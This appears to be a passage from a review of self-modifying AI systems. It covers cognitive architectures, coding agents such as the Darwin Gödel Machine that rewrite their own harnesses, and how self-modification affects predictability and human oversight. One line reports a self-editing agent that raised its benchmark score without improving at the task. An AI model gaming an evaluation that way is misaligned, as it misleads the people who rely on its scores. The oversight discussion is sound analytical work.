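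| NARS | Its inference steps and overall satisfaction | Beliefs, derived goals, compound procedures | Grammar, inference rules, control routines | Evidence |
| Ikon Flux | The code of its programs and records of their runs | Programs, including those that rewrite others | Executive and primitives; in 2009 also the drives and some initial code | Contribution to reference processes and drives |
| AERA | Records of its predictions; performance measures | Models, preconditions, some executive settings | Executive, including the procedure that creates models; drives | Accuracy of predictions |

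All six architectures have some access to their own operation, so self-inspection alone cannot explain why only Ikon Flux can rewrite the programs that do its learning. Thórisson, Nivel and Helgasson attribute the difference to the size and form of the parts designers use to build a system.

### The argument from small components

Thórisson calls the usual way of building AI constructionist because designers make every module by hand, like construction workers. In constructivist design, people supply a small starting program and principles of growth, and the system builds most of its own structure. Thórisson says his group wanted a new method because the existing ones all assumed a designer outside the system (*Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, 2014). He blames constructionist methods for systems that work only in narrow domains and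 break easily (*A New Constructivist AI*, 2012). Thórisson and colleagues expect a successful constructivist system to contain several hundred times as much self-generated code as its designers gave it.

Their case against hand-built modules runs through several papers and has five premises:

1. A system can change itself usefully only if it can predict what a changed part will do.
2. To predict this, it needs a description of the part that it can use.
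3. A large module written by hand offers no such description.
4. Small units of a few simple types do, because each one does very little.
5. The system also needs execution traces, to find out which units caused a success or failure, and write access, to replace them.

Suppose the delivery robot's route planner is a single module of 5,000 lines of C++. The robot can run the planner and time it, but cannot pick out the lines that make it prefer wide corridors, so it can only keep the whole planner or switch it off. If the planner is instead made of 200 small rules, the robot can see from its trace that the rule "prefer wide corridors" led to a slow route, and replace only that rule.

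Thórisson and Nivel also argue that to control a process finely, a system needs units that run much faster than the process itself. They suggest that in a system with response times of 250 to 500 milliseconds, a unit may have to finish within "a few CPU cycles", but the figures don't require anything so strict. A one-gigahertz processor completes 250 million cycles in 250 milliseconds. Loki, the Ikon Flux system that controlled a stage, had roughly 300,000 objects. If the processor ran each object once, one after another, each could take about 830 cycles.

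### Changing structure without a description

Genetic programming can produce new structure without predicting anything. It starts with random combinations of the available actions, tests them, and makes new programs by varying and recombining the best ones. Thórisson and colleagues list it as a form of self-programming. In Koch's terms, the changes are blind because the system never represents what the parts do.

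The drawback is the number of trials. If the delivery robot needs a procedure of eight steps and has ten operations to choose from at each step, there are 100 million possible procedures. Trying them all in a real corridor at one a minute would take about 190 years, while a simulator that tested a thousand a second would finish in about 28 hours. Genetic programming needs far fewer trials because it builds on partial successes, but most of its early programs still fail. Prediction therefore matters most when trials are slow or dangerous, and a system that can test copies of itself somewhere safe needs less prediction.

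There is also an option between random change and full prediction. In a commentary on Thórisson and Helgasson's 2012 review of architectures, Włodzisław Duch points out that "blind" variation need not be random. According to a long-standing psychological theory of creativity, people produce ideas without knowing which will work, but their experience influences which ideas occur to them, and their goals influence which they keep. The robot could use its trace in a similar way. If the trace shows that the fault lies in one of three steps, and the robot changes one step at a time, it has only 3 × 9 = 27 alternatives to try.

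A system can also learn a description of a part by watching what the part does. Antonio Chella, another commentator, cites a starfish-shaped robot that moves at random, senses the results and builds a model of its own body from them. If the robot is damaged, it updates the model. Similarly, according to Thórisson and Helgasson, OSCAR, an architecture for reasoning with incomplete knowledge, tracks the circumstances in which each of its inference methods has proved unreliable and then relies on that method less.

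Descriptions learned from the outside are good enough for choosing among parts or working around a broken one, but they are less useful for repairing a part. OSCAR can discover that a method is unreliable in certain cases, but its designers supplied the methods, and it cannot write a better one.

### When small parts are not enough

AKIRA, an open-source framework, consists of modules joined by weighted links. Modules that often succeed gain stronger links, and related modules form coalitions to handle larger tasks. But the procedure inside each module never changes, and the running system cannot create new modules. Thórisson and Helgasson conclude that AKIRA can solve a problem only if some combination of its existing procedures can. Smaller modules would allow more combinations but would not remove this limit.

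Thórisson's own earlier architecture, Ymir, has a similar limit. A running Ymir system can switch its modules on and off but cannot write new ones. Ymir runs animated characters and robots that converse face to face. Its modules are usually under 100 lines long, and Thórisson and Nivel report that 50 to 80 of them cooperate in a behaviour such as taking turns in conversation.

Soar's production rules are also small and uniform, but an agent can neither read nor edit them because it lacks access to them. The size of the parts better explains why an agent cannot revise chunking or the decision procedure, which are large pieces of ordinary code.

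Small units help a system change its own structure only if each means something by itself, as an Ikon Flux program does. Neural networks consist of enormous numbers of simple, nearly identical units, and a program with access to the weights can read and change every one. But it is hard to tell from a single weight what the network will do.

Even meaningful units can be hard to predict in combination. Thórisson and colleagues point out that a large structure made of small blocks stays open to inspection, whereas a large module is a black box, but the system still has to work out how the blocks affect one another. Loki's 300,000 objects form about 45 billion possible pairs. Most of these pairs never interact, but a system that plans to change one object has to identify which others interact with it. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge that constructivist design may face a combinatorial explosion.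 Constructivist design also needs powerful hardware. Thórisson and Helgasson write that Ikon Flux requires considerably more processing power, memory and network speed than the other architectures they reviewed.

### Where designers draw the line

Each of these systems has a bottom layer that it cannot rewrite, even if that layer is only its processor's instruction set. Wang argues in a commentary that any system needs an "invariant core", however autonomous it is. Thórisson and Helgasson agree, at least for systems that are meant to be somewhat predictable. The designs differ in how much they put in the core. Ikon Flux's core matches patterns, runs programs and keeps records, while Soar's also selects operators and creates rules.

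Nivel and Thórisson put more into the core when they moved from Ikon Flux to AERA, whose executive includes the procedure for creating and scoring models. Of the two systems, AERA is the one for which they published evidence of learning, in the interview experiments. This counts against the idea that designers should always make the core as small as they can, although it does not show that a larger core works better, since the two systems differ in many other ways.

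A fixed core also restricts a system less than it may seem, because stored content can imitate a mechanism. Suppose one system revises a built-in inference rule and another revises an "if-then" statement that imitates the rule. The first revision counts as meta-learning and the second only as learning, but Wang considers it unfair to call the first system more autonomous for that reason. Goertzel raises much the same objection.

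A Soar programmer could use the same approach by storing a new learning method as a set of facts and writing rules that carry it out. The agent could then revise the method by storing different facts. If the agent broke its new method, the built-in learning methods would still work.

Imitation is slower, however. At 50 milliseconds per operator selection, a step that a built-in mechanism performs in one selection would take a second of simulated human time if the rules needed 20. Soar's decision procedure would also still determine when the rules could act. Because the rules could not access activation values, the agent could imitate a better way of learning routes but could not change how its memory ranks the facts it retrieves.

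Some designers do not want to make the core smaller. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, describes the specialty of Rosenbloom, who co-developed Soar, as "models of the fixed structure underlying minds". By that definition, a structure that the agent can rewrite is not part of the architecture. Brandon Rohrer describes a show of hands at a 2009 symposium on biologically inspired architectures. The audience, mostly designers, split about evenly between a system that matched people at everything but explained nothing about the brain and one that modelled every aspect of the brain but could do nothing.

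Rohrer admits that the survey was not rigorous and the choice was artificial. Still, the results suggest that many designers want a fixed architecture. This explains ACT-R better than it explains Soar or NARS, whose designers want general intelligence but fix the learning mechanisms anyway.

### CRAM, a robot whose plans are data

*The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (Beetz, Kazhoyan and Vernon, 2023) describes an architecture for robots that set and clear tables. People write the robot's general plans in an extension of the programming language Lisp. A Lisp program is a nested list, the same structure Lisp uses for data, so one plan can take another apart and rearrange it. Since a Lisp interpreter can itself be a Lisp program, CRAM's plan interpreter could in principle inspect and modify itself.

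CRAM makes its programs readable without making them tiny. A single fetch-and-place plan covers searching for an object, opening the cupboard, picking the object up with one hand or two, and recovering from failures. The robot can reason about this plan because CRAM has a formal vocabulary for plans, movements and their physical effects. CRAM also records the questions that come up while a plan is running, the answers, and whether the action succeeded. If a drawer opens, the robot can trace this back to the part of the plan responsible. (Some components may still be neural networks, which CRAM treats as black boxes.)

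CRAM has readable programs, execution traces and a language that allows rewriting, yet in 2023 it could change itself only slightly. Beetz and colleagues report a "first limited realization" in which the robot reorders or replaces the phases of a movement, for example by closing a drawer with its elbow instead of its hand. They consider such changes very useful in particular situations but seldom general.

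Larger changes were still planned. The robot would find more general plans by itself, such as stacking the plates and carrying them to the dishwasher together, or putting dishes that don't stack on a tray. It would also develop specialised plans that use what it knows about the situation to simplify a difficult task, and it would extend the plan language and its interpreter.

CRAM lacked a general way to find good changes, which the five premises do not cover. A robot may represent exactly how its plan works and identify which step wastes time, yet fail to generate a plan that uses a tray. Thórisson and colleagues recognise this difficulty, calling the step from a goal to a program that achieves it "generally ill-posed". A goal such as "clear the table faster" does not determine what the program should be.

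### Adding meta-learning to a finished architecture

Thórisson and Helgasson argue that designers must plan for meta-learning from the start. They call adding it later an "intractable problem" for most, if not all, complex systems. Thórisson and colleagues say more cautiously that adding such mechanisms is unlikely to succeed. Both papers cite 1995 work by David Garlan and colleagues on why it is hard to build software from existing parts. That work supports the general point that components carry hidden assumptions about one another, but it is not a study of learning systems. Thórisson and Helgasson describe no failed attempt to add meta-learning to a finished architecture.

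Developers have added new capabilities to finished architectures. Soar gained reinforcement learning and two long-term memories, researchers added reinforcement learning to Ymir systems, and OpenNARS gained operations that act on its own reasoning. Thórisson and Helgasson wrote that nothing in the design of NARS ruled out meta-learning.

Most of these additions put a new mechanism beside the old ones. Letting an agent revise an old mechanism is harder. To let a Soar agent revise chunking, developers would have to express chunking in a form that rules can read, report its steps to working memory, and provide a safe way to replace it. They would also have to check every part of Soar that depends on the present form of chunks. This would be difficult but possible, and because it could mean rewriting much of the program, there is good reason to plan for it early.

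The claim is also hard to test, because a thorough redesign may no longer count as the same architecture. Thórisson and Helgasson consider whether Soar's developers could make it respond in real time by running more of it in parallel, and answer that the result would be "quite a different architecture". If every successful redesign is a different architecture by definition, no example could refute the claim.

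They were pessimistic partly because no automatic system in 2012 could program well enough. They wrote that for a system like Ymir to revise its own modules, it would have to write C++ or Lisp about as well as human programmers. Coding models have since changed that, which also undermines the assumption that a system has no usable description of a large hand-written module.

### The scores in the 2012 review

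Thórisson and Helgasson compared nine architectures by asking how well each would suit an imaginary robot that could explore Mars, the Sahara, the Amazon jungle or the deep ocean without being prepared for the particular place. From this example they derived four abilities: operating in real time, managing resources, learning and meta-learning. They scored each architecture out of five on each ability, for a maximum of 20. They called the scores their "best effort", since the architectures had performed largely different tasks and no suitable common test existed.

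| Architecture | Total score | Verdict on meta-learning in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | 17 | Yes |
| CLARION | 15 | No |
| LIDA | 15 | No |
| NARS | 15 | No |
| OSCAR | 9 | Partial |
| Ymir | 8 | Not supported |
| Soar | 7 | No |
| AKIRA | 7 | No |
| ACT-R | 6 | Not supported |

The scores do not match the verdicts in the text. Soar received nothing for real-time operation or resource management and could earn at most five points for learning, so at least two of its seven points must be for meta-learning, which it lacks according to the text. CLARION, LIDA and NARS each scored 15, which would require full marks for everything else if they had received no points for meta-learning. But resource management in all three is listed as only "some", so they almost certainly received points for meta-learning too.

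The verdicts are also inconsistent. OSCAR is rated "partial" because it adapts its choice among fixed methods of reasoning, but CLARION is rated "no" even though its metacognitive subsystem chooses among fixed learning methods. The scores may count steps towards meta-learning, such as self-monitoring, while most of the verdicts require a system to change its structure. Thórisson and Helgasson do not explain the difference.

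The total scores are a poor guide to self-modification. CLARION scores eight points more than Soar, but at least five of those eight come from real-time operation and resource management. CLARION can have at most ten points for learning and meta-learning, so at least five of its 15 must come from the other two abilities. Ikon Flux, the only architecture in the review that can change its own structure, scores just two points more than three architectures that cannot.

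Thórisson was also connected to the winner, Ikon Flux, because he and Nivel wrote two papers in 2009 that presented it as a promising approach. The review calls the Ikon Flux score "indicative" because the system's principles had not yet been rigorously evaluated. Thórisson did not favour all his own work, though, since Ymir received only eight points.

Several commentators objected to what the review measured. Chella argues that an agent is autonomous only if it has a body and its long interaction with the world changes its internal structure, and possibly its shape. All nine architectures fall short of this standard because they stay much the same whatever happens to them. Chella values structural change as highly as the reviewers do, but expects it to come from bodily experience more than from the form of the software. Thórisson and Helgasson reply that they see no reason to think intelligence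 needs a particular kind of body.

Cristiano Castelfranchi points out that autonomy is always autonomy from something and in some respect. The delivery robot might plan its own routes, for instance, while people set all its goals, and a single total hides such differences. Vassilis Cutsuridis would start with perception, memory and action, and compares starting with real-time operation and meta-learning to building a house from the roof down. Nikolaos Mavridis questions why the imaginary robot has to manage alone, when people owe much of their ability to others. The reviewers answer that perception and cooperation matter too, but that they chose four abilities designers had neglected.

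Frank van der Velde describes a risk of structural change that the scores do not reflect. A child's brain changes its connections readily while it is learning language, but becomes less changeable later. Van der Velde suggests that this loss of flexibility protects what the person has learned, which continued restructuring could erase. Thórisson and Helgasson regard the loss as a biological limitation that machines need not share. They accept that a machine could be more changeable early on, but would keep it able to restructure later in case its environment or tasks changed. They do not explain in their reply how the machine would protect its existing skills while it restructured itself.

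They also concede, in answer to McCall and Franklin, that people cannot deliberately restructure their own brains. Human intelligence is therefore general without deliberate structural self-modification. They argue for building that ability into machines on the grounds that people could not complete such a system by hand.

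## Coding agents that edit their own source code

In 2012, Thórisson and Helgasson doubted that a system like Ymir could revise its own modules, because no machine could program as well as people. Language models have removed that obstacle. A model trained on large amounts of human code can read the delivery robot's 5,000-line route planner, work out roughly what each part does and write a replacement, even though nobody divided the planner into small components.

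A coding agent is a language model with a harness that gives it tools for reading, writing and running code and controls what it sees at each step. Because the harness is an ordinary program, the agent can work on it as it would on any other software.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a deliberately simple agent. Its language model was frozen, meaning that its weights never changed, and it had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are useful. Each iteration has five steps:

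1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software project.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks from a coding benchmark, and then more if it does well enough.
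5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few working children. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the chance of selection is proportional to:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solves 30 percent but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. This helped in one run, where the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

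Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The best agent scored 50 percent on SWE-bench, up from 20 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the tasks used during the run, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because the system had selected this agent for doing well on the smaller set.

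The agents had given themselves tools familiar to programmers. They learned, for example, to view particular lines of a file, to replace a single passage, and to try a problem several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. In Koch's scheme these changes are structural because they alter how the agent approaches every task. They are also reflexive if the model that reads the logs counts as part of the system.

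### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad change made all the later ones harder.

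The third row shows the test of self-modification, a version in which the starting agent rewrites the other agents and the improved agents never rewrite anything. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore came from the starting agent trying many designs and testing them. At most, the remaining points came from better agents making better changes.

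It is uncertain how much of the gain came from self-modification, because the full system also cost more to run. Its run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while the version without self-modification cost about $10,000. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the cheaper version's gains tapered off quickly, so spending more on it might not have helped much.

The full system also produced a larger share of children that could still edit code, 51.3 percent compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made all the changes. This suggests that the improved agents were more reliable at rewriting agents, though they may also have been rewriting code that was easier to change. The full system still had to discard 39 of its 80 children. Its language models could suggest plausible changes but were poor at predicting which ones would work, so the system relied heavily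 on the benchmark to identify them.

### What the agents could not change

The language model, the archive procedure, the formula for choosing parents and the benchmark stayed the same throughout. The agents also had no control over the step that proposed each improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could retrain its own model, but they did not try this.

Ikon Flux has a small fixed core compared with these coding agents. Their fixed part includes the language model, which supplies nearly all of their knowledge of programming. An agent can rewrite its tools and working methods, but it cannot read or revise the model.

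### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

In at least one case, a self-editing agent raised its score without getting any better at the task. Results on tasks not used to select the agent are therefore stronger evidence of improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did fairly well by this standard. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2 percent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the starting agent's 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the finished agents with different language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of tasks and the starting agent solved 19 percent. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by just over one point with each of two other models. This is weak support for their view that the improvements carry over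 between models.

Later systems changed different parts of the design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the success of all of an agent's descendants to guide its search, and Live-SWE-agent edits its own tools while it works on a problem.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent does a kind of research in which it repeatedly edits a program to raise a score within a fixed budget. After each rewrite, the inner agent works on a set of research tasks, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the resulting programs do better on data the inner agent has never seen.

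In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Two further runs accepted four and two. Srikanth and colleagues then used four benchmarks not used in the selection to compare the final agent with the first one and with an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
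| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions (percentile, 0–1) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the first on all four. It clearly beat the engineers' agent in the programming contests, but its lead on the two machine-learning benchmarks is about the size of the margin of error. The weather result is the most surprising, because none of the selection tasks resembled forecasting, but it rests on a single task that each agent attempted three times.

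Testing agents is expensive. Srikanth and colleagues capped spending at $5 per attempt on the first two benchmarks in the table and $15 per attempt on the weather task. With repeated attempts, testing one agent on all three could cost $875, and the system also had to grade its candidates during the run.

The outer agent in this run was the engineers' own and did not change. If only the inner agent counts as the system, AIDE² is a case of one program improving another. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that people now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops of this kind, in which the language model is frozen and something outside it improves.

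### Editing the procedure for improvement

An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own source code, since that is a coding task. Other skills do not carry over, so an agent could become an excellent judge of scientific papers without getting any better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that rewrites code into one program, and letting the rewriting part edit both. The system can therefore change the step that decides what to improve, which people had written for the earlier system. The formula for choosing parents and the evaluation method stayed fixed in the main experiments.

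One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. On held-out papers, the median score over five runs rose from 0 to 71 percent. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a fairer comparison is the 63 percent scored by a reviewing agent that people designed. The other task was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The system practised on walking and then had to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which the robot does best by jumping. The system's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

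With its rewriting part frozen, the system scored only 0 on paper review and 0.213 on the robot task. An older Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59 percent and 0.348. The new system did not need this manual work because it could edit its own procedure, but its lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant.

### A better agent or a better learner

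Most of these results show that the search found a better agent, but not necessarily a better learner. The *Hyperagents* experiments include a test for the latter that is similar to Koch's transfer test.

The researchers took systems that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the rewriting part and let it produce up to 50 new versions of the part that solves tasks. The median gain was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no gain for the original rewriting part. They then moved each part separately to find out where the benefit came from. The evolved rewriting part alone gave a gain of 0.62, and the evolved task-solving part alone gave 0.10.

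This comparison, which AERA's developers never made, separates a better way of improving from knowledge of the earlier tasks. The evolved rewriting parts had also acquired plausible ways to improve faster. They kept a history of scores and wrote notes for later versions, recording, for example, that one version judged papers too harshly and another had overcorrected.

The advantage may be narrower than it appears from the figures. On the grading task too, the starting agent scored zero because of its output format, so some of the gain may come from noticing and repairing such faults sooner. When the researchers let the rewriting part keep changing for 200 iterations, systems with the earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience helped the systems improve sooner, but there is little sign that it raised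 their final scores.

Weco's test was less conclusive. Srikanth and colleagues put an agent from the middle of their run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. The agents averaged 0.780 and 0.782 over three runs each. The evolved agent seemed to reach its final level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to be sure. AIDE² had become better at improving other programs within a fixed budget, which is meta-learning in a broad sense, but the test did not show that it had become better at improving itself.

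In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a frozen language model that controlled a simulated robot arm and could rewrite only its own written rules and facts. On types of task it had never practised, the arm succeeded in 42 of 99 attempts with its original instructions and in 60 to 84 with the rewritten instructions from five successful runs. Editing text was enough to produce this large gain, without any change to the agent's code.

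However, the new instructions specifically helped the model fit more movements into each of the 14 requests that Yang and Xu allowed per task. In a pilot test without that limit, the model solved 47 of 51 tasks with the original instructions. A different language model succeeded 13 times with one set of the improved instructions, compared with 21 times with the original ones.

Yang and Xu next let the system rewrite the method by which it wrote its instructions. In its first three attempts, the system filled the method with advice on operating this particular arm instead of a way of learning. After Yang and Xu prohibited this, the system kept one of three further rewrites. In fresh trials, the new method produced better instructions in three out of three runs and the old method in one out of three, but these are too few runs to show that the new method is better.

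These experiments suggest that structural self-modification can find agents that handle unfamiliar tasks better, given a reliable score and enough money to test many agents that fail. The modification mostly happens before the agent is put to use. After the search, the chosen agent uses the same tools and methods on every new task, much as a meta-trained model keeps its shared knowledge fixed. Live-SWE-agent is an exception because it continues to edit itself while working on a task. The experiments also don't compare rewriting code with rewriting instructions at equal cost, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on changing the structure.

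### AI laboratories and their models

The largest loops of this kind are in the companies that build language models. Der Spiegel (2026) asked whether today's models are already helping to develop more powerful versions of themselves. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes how the company's research team uses coding agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, commented that working with such agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did almost everywhere else.

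Whether a model that helps write training code is modifying itself depends on what counts as the system. The model alone does not modify itself, because its weights stay the same and the training produces a different model. If the system is the whole laboratory, including its staff, computers and models, it does modify itself, but laboratories did that before their models could write code. By Koch's rule, counting the laboratory as the system gives the model no new power over itself.

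Unlike the self-editing agents above, however, the wider system can change the language model. Coding agents now help the researchers who do that work.

Using coding agents more heavily does not by itself make the laboratory better at learning. Completing more tasks shows that the agents have improved, but finding out whether each new model arrives sooner would require comparing progress for a given amount of staff time and computing power. Progress could also be limited if agents are much better at some tasks than others. Suppose agents did half the work on a new model instantly, and people then did the other half at their usual speed. The project would take half as long, and further improving the agents at their half would not shorten it.

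## Effects on predictability and outside control

A system that rewrites its own programs can end up running code that none of its developers has read. This affects predictability, which is how well designers can foresee the system's behaviour from its design, and oversight, which is the ability of people outside the system to inspect, correct and stop it.

A machine can be predictable but hard to control from outside, or the reverse. A delivery robot that drives the same loop at the same speed all day is highly predictable, but nobody can oversee it if it has no stop button or radio link. A robot that chooses its routes by lottery is unpredictable, but its owner can oversee it well if it logs every choice and stops on command. The Darwin Gödel Machine was also hard to predict but easy to oversee. Its developers could not foresee which rewritten agents would work, but they could read each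 agent's code, test it and discard it.

Engineers may also have some kinds of oversight but lack others. They can read every weight in a neural network and switch the network off, but may be unable to find the weights behind a particular mistake. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) list what air traffic controllers would need from a learning system to trust it. It should be legible, so that people can read what it has learned, and traceable, so that they can follow how it reached a decision. Its functions should be small enough to verify. It should also be modular, so that controllers can turn off one learned task, such as spacing arriving aircraft, and keep the rest.

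NARS and AERA both do fairly well by these standards. People can in principle read what NARS has learned, though its record of its reasoning may grow too long for anyone to follow. AERA's models are small and its goals explicit, so people can trace its decisions at any level of detail. Bieger and Thórisson based these judgments on the systems' designs and did not run either system on the task. Thórisson helped develop AERA.

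A system may also foresee its own behaviour better than its designers can. IIIM's *AGI-11 Workshop*, the programme of a 2011 meeting on self-programming, lists prediction by the system and prediction by its designers as separate questions for discussion. AERA simulates the results of a subgoal before committing to it, so a robot running on AERA could announce its route a minute before taking it. Its owner would have time to object, even if nobody could work out the route from the design.

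### Depth, stability and ease of analysis

Thórisson and colleagues claim that deeper self-programming makes a system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyze. They support this with a general argument, not an experiment. The systems described so far provide some evidence for and against the claim.

The claim about flexibility has some support. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the system did better on paper review and robot rewards when it could edit its own rewriting procedure than when that procedure was frozen.

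Deeper changes are also likely to be less stable, because changing a procedure affects everything it later produces. If a robot's procedure for writing routes gets one route in 100 wrong, about ten of the next 1,000 routes will be bad. If the robot replaces that procedure with one that gets one route in five wrong, about 200 will be bad. VisionHOPE, the vision system that learns its own update rule, was unstable until its developers limited the size of each step.

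When the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote agents' code, the improved agents broke a smaller share of the agents they worked on than the original agent did, though they may have had easier code to work on. Shallow self-programming can also cause trouble, as it did on the magic square puzzle, where some of the rules Soar learned, called chunks, were slow to run.

How hard a system is to analyse depends heavily on the form of the parts that change. Gradient descent does not count as self-programming at any level, yet it produces weights that hardly anyone can interpret. A coding agent that rewrites its tools leaves a list of edited lines that a programmer can read, and a single Ikon Flux program can be understood from its code alone. Understanding each change is still not enough to predict what the whole system will do. Anyone tracing Loki's 300,000 objects, for example, would have had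 this problem.

Whether people catch a mistake in a self-modification depends more on how readable the change is and what tests it must pass before the system relies on it than on how deep the change is.

### Unpredictable behaviour from a fixed architecture

Thórisson and colleagues warn that a hand-written system is likely to fail in unpredictable ways when its environment differs from what its designers expected. Keeping the code fixed does not prevent this, because behaviour also depends on what the system encounters and learns.

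A robot with a fixed learning procedure, in a building with 40 junctions that each have two exits, can learn any of 2⁴⁰ combinations of preferred exits, or about 1.1 trillion. Its designers know exactly how it learns, but to predict what it will do, they would also need to know which trips it will make and what will block its way. The form of a single learned rule can also surprise designers, as when Soar's chunking leaves out a condition that mattered. In NARS, chance also affects behavior, because the system's fixed control routines use a lottery to select what to process.

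A fixed architecture can still guarantee limits on behaviour. For example, a Soar rule against a robot moving into obstacles can take precedence over any reward, but the guarantee covers only the obstacles that the robot recognises.

AERA's developers accept that its detailed behavior is unpredictable. Engineers who build a conventional real-time controller prove in advance that it will have time to run every job. This cannot be proved for AERA, because it learns what its jobs are and drops some when it is busy. According to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the system constantly modifies its "algorithms", even when it repeats the same task, and is suitable only for missions that do not require rigorous determinism. The developers nevertheless expect it to achieve its goals "consistently and reliably" within its constraints. For the delivery robot, this would mean that its owner could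 count on the parcel arriving by noon without knowing which route the robot would take.

Evidence for this kind of reliability has to come from performance. The main example is S1, the agent that learned to hold interviews. Its developers found no errors in 2013, but *About Understanding*, a later paper by Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, counts four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances. That is good enough for conversation, but for air traffic control the sample would be far too small even if it contained no errors. A system that fails 4 percent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of passing 73 independent trials. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 consecutive successful trials.

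Self-modification makes a system's behaviour harder to predict from trials, because the trials tested the system as it was at the time. If a robot rewrites its planner after 200,000 perfect trips, those trips are evidence about the new planner only if something connects it to the old one, such as a proof that both keep the robot under the same speed limit, or a change so small that most of the old behaviour remains. Designers have developed safeguards of both kinds.

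### Proving a change before making it

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design that requires a proof. Schmidhuber gives a short account of it in *2006* (2007), a retrospective on the field. The machine works as follows:

1. Its designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the original software, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function.
2. A proof searcher, which is part of the software, systematically generates pairs, each made up of a new program and a possible proof.
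3. It looks for a proof that running the new program will increase utility.
4. When it finds one, the machine runs the program, which can rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

*Gödel Machines* explains that the proof must also show that the machine would gain nothing by continuing to search for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite globally optimal, meaning the best possible according to the axioms and the utility function.

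The delivery robot might be able to prove the value of a rewrite that finds the same routes in half the time, since the speedup follows from the code and the hardware. It could hardly prove the value of avoiding the loading bay on Mondays, because the proof would need axioms describing how the people in the building behave.

Nivel and Thórisson object that even the axioms about the machine itself are impractical to write. Modern hardware and operating systems are so complex and varied that describing them completely would be daunting and expensive. They also change quickly, and industry could keep them stable only by agreeing on universal standards, which take at least two decades to establish. Nivel and Thórisson conclude that a self-programming system should give up provable optimality and learn about its own parts by experiment. For example, it could learn how its sensors normally behave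 and use this to detect faults.

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) raises further objections, which apply to Schmidhuber's own machine. One is that searching for provably useful changes is likely to take too much computation unless the designer supplies very powerful axioms. Another comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove the general statement that whatever it proves is true. A machine that reasons in such a system therefore has trouble approving a successor that will act on proofs of the same kind. It could approve one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Researchers have been looking for ways around this.

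The utility function may also be wrong, in which case the machine's proofs would lead it to an outcome that nobody wants. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*, such proofs are nearly impossible in practice, so most current self-improving systems rely on short-term benchmark results.

### What AI-written verification changes

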